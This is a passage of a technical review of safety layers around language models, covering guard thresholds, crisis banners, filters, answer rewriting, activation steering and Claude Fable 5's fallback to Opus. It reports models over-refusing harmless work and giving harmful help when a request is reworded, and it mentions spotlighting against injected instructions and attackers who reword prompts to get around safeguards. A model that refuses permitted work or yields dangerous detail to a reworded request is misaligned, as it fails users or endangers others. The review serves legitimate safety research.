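People can also review a fixed response before any user sees it. A lawyer, doctor or crisis counsellor can approve one paragraph, but not every refusal a model might write. Generated refusals sometimes begin correctly and then give unsafe help. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers checked model replies to dangerous medical questions for several failures, including this one. A fixed response can't fail this way because it contains no generated detail.

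Developers can also change when it appears without retraining anything. Many guard models give their verdict by writing the word "safe" or "unsafe", which seems to leave nothing to adjust. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) instead uses the logits that the guard model assigns to the two words:

- *p*_unsafe = e^(*z*_unsafe) / (e^(*z*_safe) + e^(*z*_unsafe))

Suppose the logit is 3 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe". The guard model would normally output "safe", but the formula gives a 12% probability of "unsafe". Using the same guard model, a children's homework service could set its threshold at 10% and block the request, while a security company could set its threshold at 60% and let it through.

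*SAFETY SENTRY* has a similar setting, a threshold that the operator chooses by hand, perhaps after some trial and error. This is still much easier than retraining the model, because an operator who chooses a bad threshold can change it back.

### From a risk score to a replaced answer

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, describe a complete layer that is simple enough to follow from start to finish. It consists of about 200 lines of Python and needs no guard model:

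1. A set of text patterns checks the request for ten categories of harm, signs of harmful intent and attempts to get around safeguards. The matches add up to a risk score from 0 to 4. Harmless phrases such as "kill a process" lower the score, unless the request also looks like an attempt to get around safeguards.
2. The layer adds safety guidance to the system prompt for whatever the patterns found.
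3. If the request includes an outside document, the layer marks it off and tells the model to treat it as data, in case it contains hidden instructions. This technique is called spotlighting.
4. The model writes its answer. If the risk score has reached the threshold and the answer is procedural, with numbered steps, code or quantities, the layer replaces it with a short refusal and a safe alternative. It leaves refusals alone.

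Only the fourth step is an override. It applies only when the request is risky and the answer is procedural, so a flagged question about the history of a poison could still get a reply in ordinary prose. Harmful prose can get through for the same reason. In an early test with Claude Haiku 4.5, all the harmful answers that got past the layer were persuasive political misinformation or unlicensed professional advice. A fabricated political post needs no numbered steps or quantities, so it would probably not have triggered the fourth step.

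Khan and colleagues later tested a revised version on six models, with 225 attacks per model. The table gives the share of attacks that led to an unsafe result.

| Model | No layer | Spotlighting only | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
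| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% |

The full layer made a statistically significant difference for MAI Code and Gemma, the two models that were least safe without it. Even this is weak evidence, because Khan and colleagues ran each model only once per condition and made eighteen such comparisons, about one of which would look significant by chance alone.

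The override probably contributed little to the benefit. The patterns flagged 38.7% of the attacks and 5.3% of the harmless requests, so the override could not have affected the other 61% of attacks. If replacing answers had been important, the flagged attacks should have ended more safely than the ones the patterns missed, but there was no significant difference. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contained different kinds of requests, and Khan and colleagues never tested the override by itself. They attribute the benefit to the system prompt and spotlighting.

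The layer flagged 38.7% of attacks, but only 0.4% once their wording was disguised in simple ways. It then did harm, because when it found nothing suspicious, it added a line telling the model that the layer had detected no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. Khan and colleagues tried disguised versions of 25 harmful agent tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed none of them without the layer and four with it, while MAI Code completed three without it and seven with it. Rewording the line so that it no longer implied the request was safe reduced these counts to zero and two, respectively. But removing or rewording the line also made all four tested models refuse more harmless tool tasks, by 4 to 28 percentage points.

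The effect on over-refusal therefore depends on both the prompt's wording and the override. In an earlier test on 290 held-out requests, the layer cut GPT-5.3-Codex's refusal rate on harmless requests from 13.3% to 5.3% but left Claude Haiku 4.5's unchanged at 28.0%. Many of the refusals in these tests were only statements that the model had no tools to run.

### Crisis messages

The best-known fixed texts in chatbots are messages for people who may be thinking of suicide. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a classifier over active conversations. When it flags one, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call or resources for their country. The contacts come from ThroughLine, a company with a verified network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. Users in the United States and Canada see the 988 Lifeline, for example, and those in Britain see the Samaritans.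 A later Anthropic help page also lists a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking.

The banner appears alongside Claude's reply, so by the definition used here it isn't an override. Keeping the reply makes sense, because the earlier calculation assumed that blocking a harmful request leaves no harm, and that assumption fails for a person in crisis. Let *D* be the harm left after a block. Blocking now beats softening only when

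- *p* > (*B* − *S*) / (*B* − *S* + *R* − *D*)

With *D* = 30 and the other costs as before, the threshold rises from 15% to 31%. If *D* is as large as *R*, no probability is high enough to justify a block. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may well be worse off after a curt refusal than after a careful reply with a phone number.

A banner also inconveniences a harmless user very little, so the classifier can have a low threshold. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as apparent disclosures of suicidal thoughts. A novelist may find the banner irritating, but she still gets help with her chapter.

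The models don't always handle these conversations well without support. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 78% of the longer conversations. The banner gives the user a way to reach a person even when the model's reply is inadequate. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when its testers signalled self-harm, including a way to call or text 988 from the app.

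A fixed message helps only if something triggers it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, which can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988. They wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and submitted 16 variants of each. Only four of the 14 descriptions triggered the banner, and the other ten never did in 160 responses.

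The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't considered a method than for patients who had one in mind, which is close to the reverse of what a clinician would want. For one patient with a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results. These were written cases rather than real conversations, and OpenAI may have changed the tool since. But expert review of the banner's text would not have fixed this, because the fault lay in what triggered the banner.

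### What medical filters replaced

Li and colleagues' medical benchmark shows the effect of replacing an already safe reply with a block. They wrote 1,100 dangerous medical queries, 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and added 1,000 harmless questions from a US medical licensing exam. Four filters screened each request before the model processed it. If a filter flagged a request, the user got a standard refusal.

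The paper gives some figures twice, and they don't always agree:

| Filter | Recall, as reported | Recall, from the counts | False-positive rate, main text | False-positive rate, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 96.6% | 3.8% | not given |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 98.5% | 94.9% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

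The discrepancies don't change the overall pattern. The best filters caught nearly all the dangerous queries but blocked up to one in 14 ordinary exam questions. OpenAI's filter raised almost no false alarms but missed more than half of the dangerous queries. One of the harmless questions that Llama Guard blocked was about easing breathing distress in dying patients.

The filters' effect on the final replies depended on the model behind them. Without a filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an unsafe answer to 1.6% of the dangerous queries. Adding Llama Guard reduced that to 0.1%, or about 16 fewer unsafe answers, but it also reduced the model's score for safe helpfulness from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. This score rewards replies that leave out the dangerous detail but still give sound medical guidance, such as a general safety principle and advice to see a doctor. The model had been giving such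 replies to almost every query, and the filter blocked them.

The scoring explains the size of the drop. A bare block gets zero for safe helpfulness, so a filter that blocks 98.6% of the queries can't leave a score above 1.4, however the model answers the rest. The same arithmetic helps with one of the discrepancies. If ShieldGemma had blocked only 94.9% of the queries, the score should have been near 5. It was 1.3, so the reported recall of 98.5% is more likely to be right than the count.

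Without a filter, OpenBioLLM-8B, a model specialised in medicine, gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of the dangerous queries and scored only 37.6 on safe helpfulness, so it had much more room to improve. Llama Guard reduced the rate of unsafe answers to 0.1%.

The calculation can include the probability *q* that the model would give a harmful answer to a harmful request. The expected loss from answering is then *pqM* instead of *pM*, and if blocking is the only alternative, it should start when *p* reaches *B* / (*B* + *qM*). With the earlier values of *B* and *M*, the threshold is about 38% for Llama, where *q* is 1.6%, and 1.6% for OpenBioLLM, where *q* is 61.8%. People trying to get around a model's refusals will raise *q*, so a developer shouldn't rely on a figure from a fixed list of queries. Even so, a filter can be much less strict in front of a model that rarely gives harmful answers.

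Fixed responses don't have to cause this loss either. A standard refusal scored zero because it contained no guidance. A developer could write a different text for each category, such as one with a poison centre's number for questions about overdoses, and still review every word in advance.

### Dead ends and suggested questions

A harmless user who gets a fixed response often doesn't know what to try next. Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *Carolina Guide*, ran into this problem with a chatbot that answers questions about academic rules at the University of South Carolina, where bad advice could delay someone's graduation. The chatbot won't recommend courses, speculate about how a petition will turn out or handle personal data. It detects such requests before looking anything up and answers them with a template. A second check corrects small violations in draft answers and rejects drafts with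 serious ones.

Students sometimes ask a legitimate question in words that trigger a refusal. So when the system rejects a request as out of scope, it searches the university's policy documents for keywords from the request. If it finds related material, it writes alternative questions that it is allowed to answer and shows them as buttons. A student who asks which electives to take might see a button labelled "Which electives count towards the degree?" The search adds about 150 milliseconds.

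The buttons reduce *B*, the burden a block places on a harmless user. The new question has to pass the same checks, so the buttons don't loosen the rules. A suggestion may miss what the student wanted to know, however. Torkian and Zhou haven't yet studied whether students click on the buttons or find them useful.

Their test of the refusals was small. The system refused 12 of the 14 requests it should have refused and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. It refused all five requests for course recommendations and all three involving personal data, but only four of five requests for speculation. It also should have refused a question about the university's Aiken campus, but answered it with the rules for Columbia.

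## Rewriting the request or the answer

Rewriting is meant to give a harmless user something useful on the first attempt, instead of a refusal and a suggestion to ask again. The earlier comparison implies that it is worthwhile only if it spares harmless users much of the burden of being blocked and still prevents most of the harm. Some of the methods below do one of these well and the other badly.

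Most people who ask "How do thieves open locked cars without a key?" are probably worried about their own car, but a detailed answer would also help a thief. The table uses invented outputs to show four ways to change how a model handles this question.

| What changes | Input | Step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The question | The layer adds a note telling the model to stay general and advise owners | An overview of car theft with advice on prevention |
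| Part of the answer | An answer with working detail | The layer blanks out the words that score as harmful | The same answer with gaps |
| The whole answer | The question and the model's first answer, a refusal | The layer tells the model to try again, with safety guidance | A new answer, or another refusal |
| The model's activations | The activations for the question | The layer adds a set of numbers to them at each token | A short refusal, then help with protecting a car |

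Shifting the activations isn't strictly an override, but it serves the same purpose.

### Adding instructions to the request

A system prompt gives the model the same rules for every request. Manczak, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *PrimeGuard*, wrote separate instructions for each one, using two copies of the same language model. The guard copy sees all of the operator's rules, while the main copy sees only the instructions to be helpful. The guard copy classifies the request and writes a tip on how to handle it:

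- If it finds no violation, the main copy answers with a tip that encourages helpfulness.
- If it finds a direct violation, the main copy gets a tip to refuse politely.
- If it finds a potential violation, as it might for the car question, the guard copy reconsiders the request and writes the reply itself.

The share of safe responses to prohibited requests rose from 60.8% to 97.0% with Mixtral-8x22B, a large open model at the time. Its helpfulness on ordinary requests rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.29 on a five-point scale, and its refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 0.8% to zero. But over-refusal rose from zero to 10.4% with the smaller Mistral-7B and from 12% to 20% with Phi-3-mini, the smallest of the three. A small model is probably worse at classifying requests, and here the same model has to both classify the request and respond to it.

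Manczak and colleagues also tried treating every request to Mistral-7B as a potential violation. This cut unsafe responses by a third and false refusals by 62%, but helpfulness fell from 4.01 to 3.5. The model handled borderline requests better but gave worse answers to ordinary ones.

A layer can also edit the user's words. The guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) masks the words that most raise a prompt's risk score and fills the gaps with safer ones, aiming to make the prompt safe with as few edits as possible. But even a small edit can turn the prompt into a different question. If "thieves" became "owners" in the car question, the model would explain what to do after locking the keys inside, which wouldn't help someone worried about theft and might still help a thief.

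### Removing part of the answer

*HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removes the harmful words from an answer and leaves the rest. The system reads the model's activations. One detector scores the text so far, and if the score passes a threshold, the system enters redaction mode. A second detector then scores each token in its context, and the system replaces any token that passes a second threshold with a redaction mark.

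The model itself continues from the original token, so the rest of the answer stays fluent, but a later sentence could reveal what the mark hides.

Mei and colleagues, who published the work at a conference in July 2026, report an F1 score above 90%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. In the 2024 version, the 90% comes from the more lenient of two scoring rules. Under the strict rule, the system had a precision of 85% and a recall of 87% with Llama 3, so about 15% of the tokens it removed were harmless and about 13% of the harmful ones stayed in. How much these errors matter depends on which tokens they involve. A single quantity left in an answer could be its only dangerous part, but F1 gives every token equal weight.

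The system lowered the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, by at most 1.4 points. The system's training data included XSTest prompts, so XSTest couldn't fairly measure its over-refusal.

### Generating the answer again

A layer that only blocks can't lower over-refusal, because any harmless request that the model refuses stays refused, and the layer's false alarms add more refusals. RISA, the system by Chang and colleagues that checks whether the model's first answer is a refusal, can also correct a wrong refusal by making the model try again.

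RISA scores the request in up to two steps. First, a set of fixed patterns looks for clear cases and gives a score of 0.05 for a harmless context or 0.95 for an obviously harmful request. If no pattern matches, a linear probe computes the score from the model's activations at the last token of the request. If those activations are unusually far from the probe's training examples, RISA gives no score. The action then depends on both the score and the first answer:

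| Score of the request | The model answered | The model refused |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Keep the answer | Try again with safety guidance |
| Between the thresholds | Keep the answer | Keep the refusal |
| At or above the upper threshold | Send a fixed refusal | Keep the refusal |
| No score | Keep the answer | Keep the refusal |

For Qwen3-4B, one of the three models tested, the thresholds are 0.57 and 0.70. If this model refused the car question, it would have to try again if the request scored 0.4, but the refusal would stand if the request scored 0.6. Full working instructions would also get through at 0.6, because RISA scores only the request and doesn't check how much detail the answer contains.

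Chang and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each model, using 100 harmful and 75 harmless prompts. They place one cut-off just below the fifth-lowest score among the harmful prompts and another just above the third-highest score among the harmless ones. The smaller cut-off becomes the lower threshold, and the larger becomes the upper threshold. If every prompt gets a score and new requests resemble these, at most about 5% of harmful requests will score low enough for a second try, and at most about 4% of harmless ones will score high enough for a forced refusal.

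The main test ran three small open models on 500 harmful prompts and 300 harmless prompts that look risky. The probes were trained on 1,188 other prompts. HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer are sets of harmful requests, and OR-Bench tests for over-refusal. The table gives refusal rates before and after adding RISA.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful | 68% → 90% | 67% → 98% | 77% → 95% |
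| Do-Not-Answer, harmful | 63% → 86% | 50% → 94% | 55% → 92% |
| XSTest, harmful | 81% → 93% | 81% → 96% | 78% → 93% |
| OR-Bench, harmless | 26% → 24% | 4% → 8% | 55% → 46% |
| XSTest, harmless | 12% → 15% | 4% → 14% | 7% → 13% |

Refusals of harmful requests rose in every case. On the harmless prompts, only two of the six changes were statistically significant: over-refusal fell for Qwen3-4B on OR-Bench and rose for Llama on XSTest.

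Separating RISA's two actions explains the mixed result. When RISA could only trigger second tries, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell for all three models, including from 55% to 45% for Qwen3-4B. When it could only force refusals, over-refusal rose for every model on both harmless sets. The full system combines both effects, so it helps most with a model that already refuses too much.

A second try often fails, however. A wrong refusal is corrected only if RISA orders a second try and the model then answers. Qwen3-4B refused 107 of the 200 OR-Bench prompts, and RISA ordered a second try for 84 of them (79%). But over-refusal fell by only about 20 prompts, so roughly a quarter of the second tries produced an answer, and about 19% of the wrong refusals were corrected. These figures are approximate because RISA and the final evaluation used different tools to detect refusals. A forced refusal can't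 fail in this way because its text is fixed.

On XSTest, the three models wrongly refused a total of 29 harmless prompts, and RISA triggered a retry for only seven of them.

The gains on harmful prompts also look larger than they are. Without RISA, Llama-3.2-3B refused only half of the Do-Not-Answer prompts, but two automated judges rated an average of only 3% of its replies unsafe. RISA replaced 121 of the 200 replies with a fixed refusal, so it must have discarded many safe ones, much as the medical filters did. The benefit was larger on HarmBench, where unsafe replies from the same model fell from 29% to 2%.

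RISA rarely interfered with ordinary questions. It changed none of the answers to 1,319 maths word problems. On 3,153 exam questions in science and maths, it wrongly replaced 47 answers for Qwen2.5-3B, five for Llama and two for Qwen3-4B. The second tries added about 10% to Qwen3-4B's generation time on a set of safety prompts and almost nothing to Llama's.

A second try counts as an override, so it lowers the pass rate even when it corrects a mistake. RISA intervened on about 44% of the OR-Bench prompts sent to Qwen3-4B, which left a pass rate of 56%. Even so, more users would have got an answer with RISA than without it.

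### The smallest change that prevents harm

Neither RISA's score nor its fixed refusal says how much of an answer needs to change. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, start from a principle of the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg: a restriction is justified only if no milder one would prevent the harm. The model should therefore make the smallest change that prevents harm and preserve the user's access to information. It works in three steps:

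1. The model answers the original request.
2. It rewrites the request, keeping the legitimate need and removing the harmful detail. It follows eleven general principles and more specific guidance for the type of harm.
3. It rewrites its first answer with both versions of the request in front of it.

For the car question, the second step might produce "How do car thefts happen, and how can I protect my car?" The third step would turn a refusal into a general explanation with advice on prevention.

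Manoranjan and colleagues tested this on seven open models and used another model to judge which answer was more helpful. On the 939 Do-Not-Answer prompts, the judge rated Qwen3.5-27B's rewritten answer more helpful 70.1% of the time and its original 3.7% of the time. The rewritten answers were also rated more helpful for every other model except Mistral 7B, whose rewrites mostly repeated the original response and lost 55.2% of comparisons. The judge almost always rated the two versions as equally safe. In a sample of 50 comparisons, it agreed with the majority of human raters on helpfulness only about three-quarters of the time.

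The benefit of rewriting depended heavily on the request. For explicitly harmful prompts, the judge preferred the rewritten answer 63.4% of the time and the original 21.4%. For harmless prompts, it preferred each about equally often (31.9% and 32.0%). This supports RISA's approach of leaving acceptable answers alone, because rewriting them takes extra computing time for no average gain.

The experiments also give a reason to prefer rewriting the answer over rewriting the request. When Manoranjan and colleagues left out the rewritten request, Qwen3.5-27B's results on Do-Not-Answer barely changed. When they did not rewrite the answer, the judge preferred the original response 76.0% of the time. The main tests show that the procedure can make answers more helpful, but they do not show that it finds the smallest change, because none of them measured the size of the changes.

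*PolicyMem* (2026) adds a safety check after each rewrite and sends a fixed refusal if the rewrites keep failing. After one rewrite, 99.1% of the flagged answers passed the check, and only 0.1% ended in the fixed refusal. But just 77% of rewrites met all three criteria of safety, preserved information and helpfulness. A loop that stops at the first safe version can return a useless answer because it checks only for safety.

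### Steering the model as it writes

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, shift the model's activations during the first generation, so they don't need a second. They compute two directions by subtracting one average activation from another, as Aziz and colleagues did for harmfulness. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages for harmful prompts that the model refuses and those it answers. The alternative direction is the difference between the averages for refusals that give a reason and suggest something safer, and for bare refusals. They then remove any part of the alternative direction that overlaps with the refusal direction.

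The system steers only if the activations for the request already point towards refusal on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths at token *i* of an answer of up to 512 tokens are:

- refusal: 1.5 × (1 − √(*i*/512))
- alternative: 1.0 × (1 + √(*i*/512))

These start at 1.5 and 1.0, reach 0.75 and 1.5 by token 128, and end at 0 and 2.0. A reply to the car question would therefore begin by declining to explain break-ins, then move on to steering-wheel locks and alarms.

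On four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama's replies that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the share of alternatives that contained unsafe material also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the model was also offering far more alternatives, unsafe ones rose from about 2% of all replies to about 13%. For any dangerous subject, that harm outweighs the benefit. Steering with the alternative direction alone produced unsafe material in 24.9% of alternatives, so the opening refusal helps somewhat.

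Qwen2.5-7B already offered alternatives in about 90% of its replies and gained nothing from steering. Compliance with XSTest's safe prompts stayed at 93.6% for Llama and fell from 96.8% to 95.2% for Qwen, so the method added little over-refusal and didn't reduce it.

### Training the model to give a limited answer

All these methods correct a learned policy that refuses too much or answers too fully. Manoranjan and colleagues instead trained each model to give the limited answer directly, by fine-tuning it on its own rewritten answers. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B beat the original in 89.7% of comparisons and lost 9.1%, without any rewriting at inference.

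OpenAI took this route with GPT-5. Its earlier training taught models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with OpenAI's o3, which gave detailed technical instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic material in response to a neutrally worded question but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

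Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of full answers, limited answers and refusals that suggest alternatives. In the reinforcement-learning stage, two other models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (*h*) and one for safety (*s*). The reward is their product:

- *r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose the model gets the car question. Detailed instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview with advice for owners might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training would favour the overview. OpenAI's policy allows broad overviews of the methods car thieves use, though the model should still refuse a user who states an intention to do harm.

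Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training by building two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which differed only in the type of safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. Among safe replies to malicious requests, those from the safe-completion version scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because they offered cautions and alternatives where the other version refused.

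Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking also beat o3 on safety and helpfulness, but those models differ in many other ways.

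GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were also less serious than o3's. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

An override can still catch some of the remaining unsafe responses. Reviewers rated about 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses on illicit topics unsafe or borderline unsafe. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion version did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, which are among the easiest for a classifier to recognise. A separate classifier makes different mistakes from the model and is easier to adjust. But it needs to score the answer rather than the request, or it will block the limited answers that the model has learned to give.

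Training can provide some of this flexibility too. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to classify each request and then comply, guide the user towards something safer, or reject. Operators can use the prompt to choose the action for most categories, but training fixes the limits for the most serious ones. With guiding as the default, 95.9% of the model's responses on public safety tests were safe. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b reached 97.6%, but on two of the tests it scored only 0.03 to 0.04 out of 1 for helpfulness, mostly because it refused outright. Si and colleagues' model can still misclassify requests, so an outside check would remain useful.

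### Wrong answers and hidden changes

A rewritten answer can look complete and be wrong, whereas a user who gets a refusal at least knows that the question is still open. Most of the evaluations above would miss such errors because they score safety and helpfulness rather than accuracy.

Kwon and colleagues checked accuracy on maths problems, where a right answer is easy to verify. ALTSTEER barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple word problems, which went from 74.6% to 74.3%. CAST, an older steering method tested for comparison, cut it to 0.4% because it intervened on harmless maths questions. Many of those failures were probably refusals, which a user would notice much more easily than a slightly altered calculation.

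Removing words can also change the meaning of the surrounding text. If the layer deletes a safety warning or the word "not", the remaining text may be more dangerous than the original. HiddenGuard's marks at least show the reader where something is missing.

The other methods leave no such trace unless the developer adds one. Someone who gets a general answer to the car question may assume the model knows nothing more, which does little harm. A security researcher who gets a deliberately vague analysis could spend days looking for a fault in their own work. Claude Fable 5's undisclosed limits, covered later, raise the same problem in a commercial product. Hidden rewrites also mislead anyone who tests the model, because the scores measure the model and the layer together.

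A short notice that the layer has changed the answer would prevent much of this confusion. An attacker could also learn from the notice that a safeguard had intervened, but they could learn nearly as much from an ordinary refusal.

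## Handing the request to another model

A fallback sends the user's request, unchanged, to a different model. The user gets a complete reply instead of an edited one, but loses whatever the first model would have done better.

### Why Fable 5 hands over to Opus

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with built-in fallback on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. The main difference is that Fable has classifiers that check requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead of Fable.

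Anthropic's main reason was that Fable could give an attacker help unavailable elsewhere, while the same questions often come from people defending networks or developing drugs. The company could have held the model back until its classifiers were better at telling the two apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company chose to release the model with classifiers that flagged too much and to make each mistake less frustrating for users, since an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

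The biology and chemistry classifier was the broadest. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Anthropic hadn't trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they did better than specialised protein models. Someone could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus, so at launch Fable handed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to another model.

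Opus 4.8 can also help an attacker, but anyone can already ask it the same question directly, so passing it a dangerous request gives the attacker nothing new. This is a good argument for using an already public model as the fallback, but it wouldn't apply to a model that people could reach only by triggering the classifier.

Anthropic's published cybersecurity tests don't measure how much an attacker could do with the fallback model's answers, because the testers set Fable to block flagged requests rather than pass them to Opus. Fable made no progress on the offensive tasks, which shows only that the classifiers caught them.

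At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't give a pass rate for requests, because a session with one flagged request counts the same as a session with fifty. The average also hides large differences between users, such as marketing writers and virologists.

### One request through the interface

Suppose a company runs a programming tutor on Fable 5 with fallback switched on, and a student asks how a buffer overflow works. This is a common programming error that attackers exploit and every security course covers. The classifier wrongly flags the question. Under the rules that Anthropic documented in November 2026, the request goes through these steps:

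1. The tutor's software sends the question to Fable 5 with the fallback setting on "default".
2. The classifier flags the question before Fable has written anything and gives it the category "cyber".
3. The programming interface (API) looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category and sends it the same question.
4. The software receives a single response. One field names the model that answered, a marker records the switch and its category, and a usage record lists both attempts.

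Without the fallback setting, the process ends after the second step. The software receives an empty answer with the stop reason "refusal", the category and a short explanation. The API reports this as a successful request, so a company that monitors only its error rate won't notice the refusal. Sending the question to Fable again will usually produce another refusal.

The developer can replace the default with a list of up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. This suits a company that has tested its product on a particular model. If the fallback model is overloaded or the company has used up its allowance for that model, the user still gets the refusal, so a developer who expects many flags needs spare capacity on both models. The setting covers only one call, so an agent that starts other agents has to include it in every call they make.

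At launch, Anthropic planned to have Opus 4.8 answer requests that looked like distillation. But requests for a model's internal reasoning, which a competitor could use as training material, have no fallback model, and Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead. Harmless software can easily trigger the classifier for these requests, for example by asking for a "reasoning" field in the output or a scratchpad section before the answer. If the instruction is in a system prompt that the user never sees, rewording the question won't help.

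### A refusal halfway through an answer

The classifier can also fire after Fable has started writing. If the tutor shows the answer as it arrives and the flag comes after two paragraphs, Opus receives those paragraphs and continues from where they stop, with a marker showing where it took over. It doesn't receive Fable's internal reasoning or any unfinished tool call. If the paragraphs were leading to a particular example, Opus has to infer which one.

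The label at the start of the response still names Fable, because the API sent it before the flag. Software that reads only this label will attribute the whole answer to Fable. If the tutor instead waits for the complete answer before showing anything, the API drops Fable's two paragraphs and Opus starts again from the question. If there is no fallback, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer.

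These records have become more informative since the launch. In June, according to Bricken and colleagues, a streamed answer had no switch marker if the classifier fired before the first word. The November version puts the marker at the start of such answers.

### An hour with the fallback model

For about an hour after a switch, the API keeps a record of which model took over and sends later turns of the conversation straight to it. Otherwise, Fable would probably refuse every later turn too, because the flagged question is still part of the conversation, and the developer might have to pay for each attempt. The API stores a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the conversation so far rather than the text.

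One false positive can therefore affect many harmless requests. Suppose the student asks 40 questions within the hour and the classifier wrongly flags only the fifth. Opus answers that one and the 35 that follow. The classifier flagged 2.5% of the questions, but the pass rate is 10%, because Fable answered only four. For a service like this, a developer may learn more from the share of sessions with a fallback than from the share of requests that a classifier flags.

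The later turns have no switch marker because no model refused them. A developer who counts markers would find one fallback in this conversation instead of 36, and has to check the usage records for the right number. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so Fable may occasionally get a later turn. A new conversation without the flagged question has a different fingerprint and should start with Fable again. When several agents work on one task, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the fallback model.

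### Who pays for a refusal

At launch, Anthropic charged nothing for a refusal that came before any output. By November, the charge depended on the category:

| Category | What the classifier looks for | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with cyberattacks | No |
| bio | Help with biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
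| reasoning_extraction | Requests for the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic introduced the charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, since someone who tries thousands of wordings now pays for each failed attempt. To limit the cost to everyone else, it charges only in categories where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026. But if a refusal comes partway through an answer, the developer pays for the input and the text already written in every category.

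Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a refusal on a 100,000-token conversation would cost $1 in the "bio" category and nothing in "cyber", before any discount for repeated text. A developer who uses a fallback also pays for the second model's answer.

Even with "low volumes of false positives," a drug researcher could pay for refusals of entirely legitimate work. Anthropic uses "false positives" for flags on material outside a classifier's intended scope. In August 2026 the biology classifier's scope still included toxicology and molecular design, so refusals of legitimate work in those fields would not be counted.

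Anthropic refunds one cost of switching models. An API can store a conversation that a model has already processed, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal input price. The second model has no stored copy, and creating one costs at least 1.25 times the normal price. Bricken and colleagues explain that Anthropic charges the lower reading rate after a fallback, so 100,000 stored tokens cost as much as 10,000 ordinary ones instead of at least 125,000.

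### What fallback preserves

The clearest measurements come from Vals AI, a company that tests models and scored Fable 5 in two ways. In one, Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. In the other, each refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the results:

| Test | With fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
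| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
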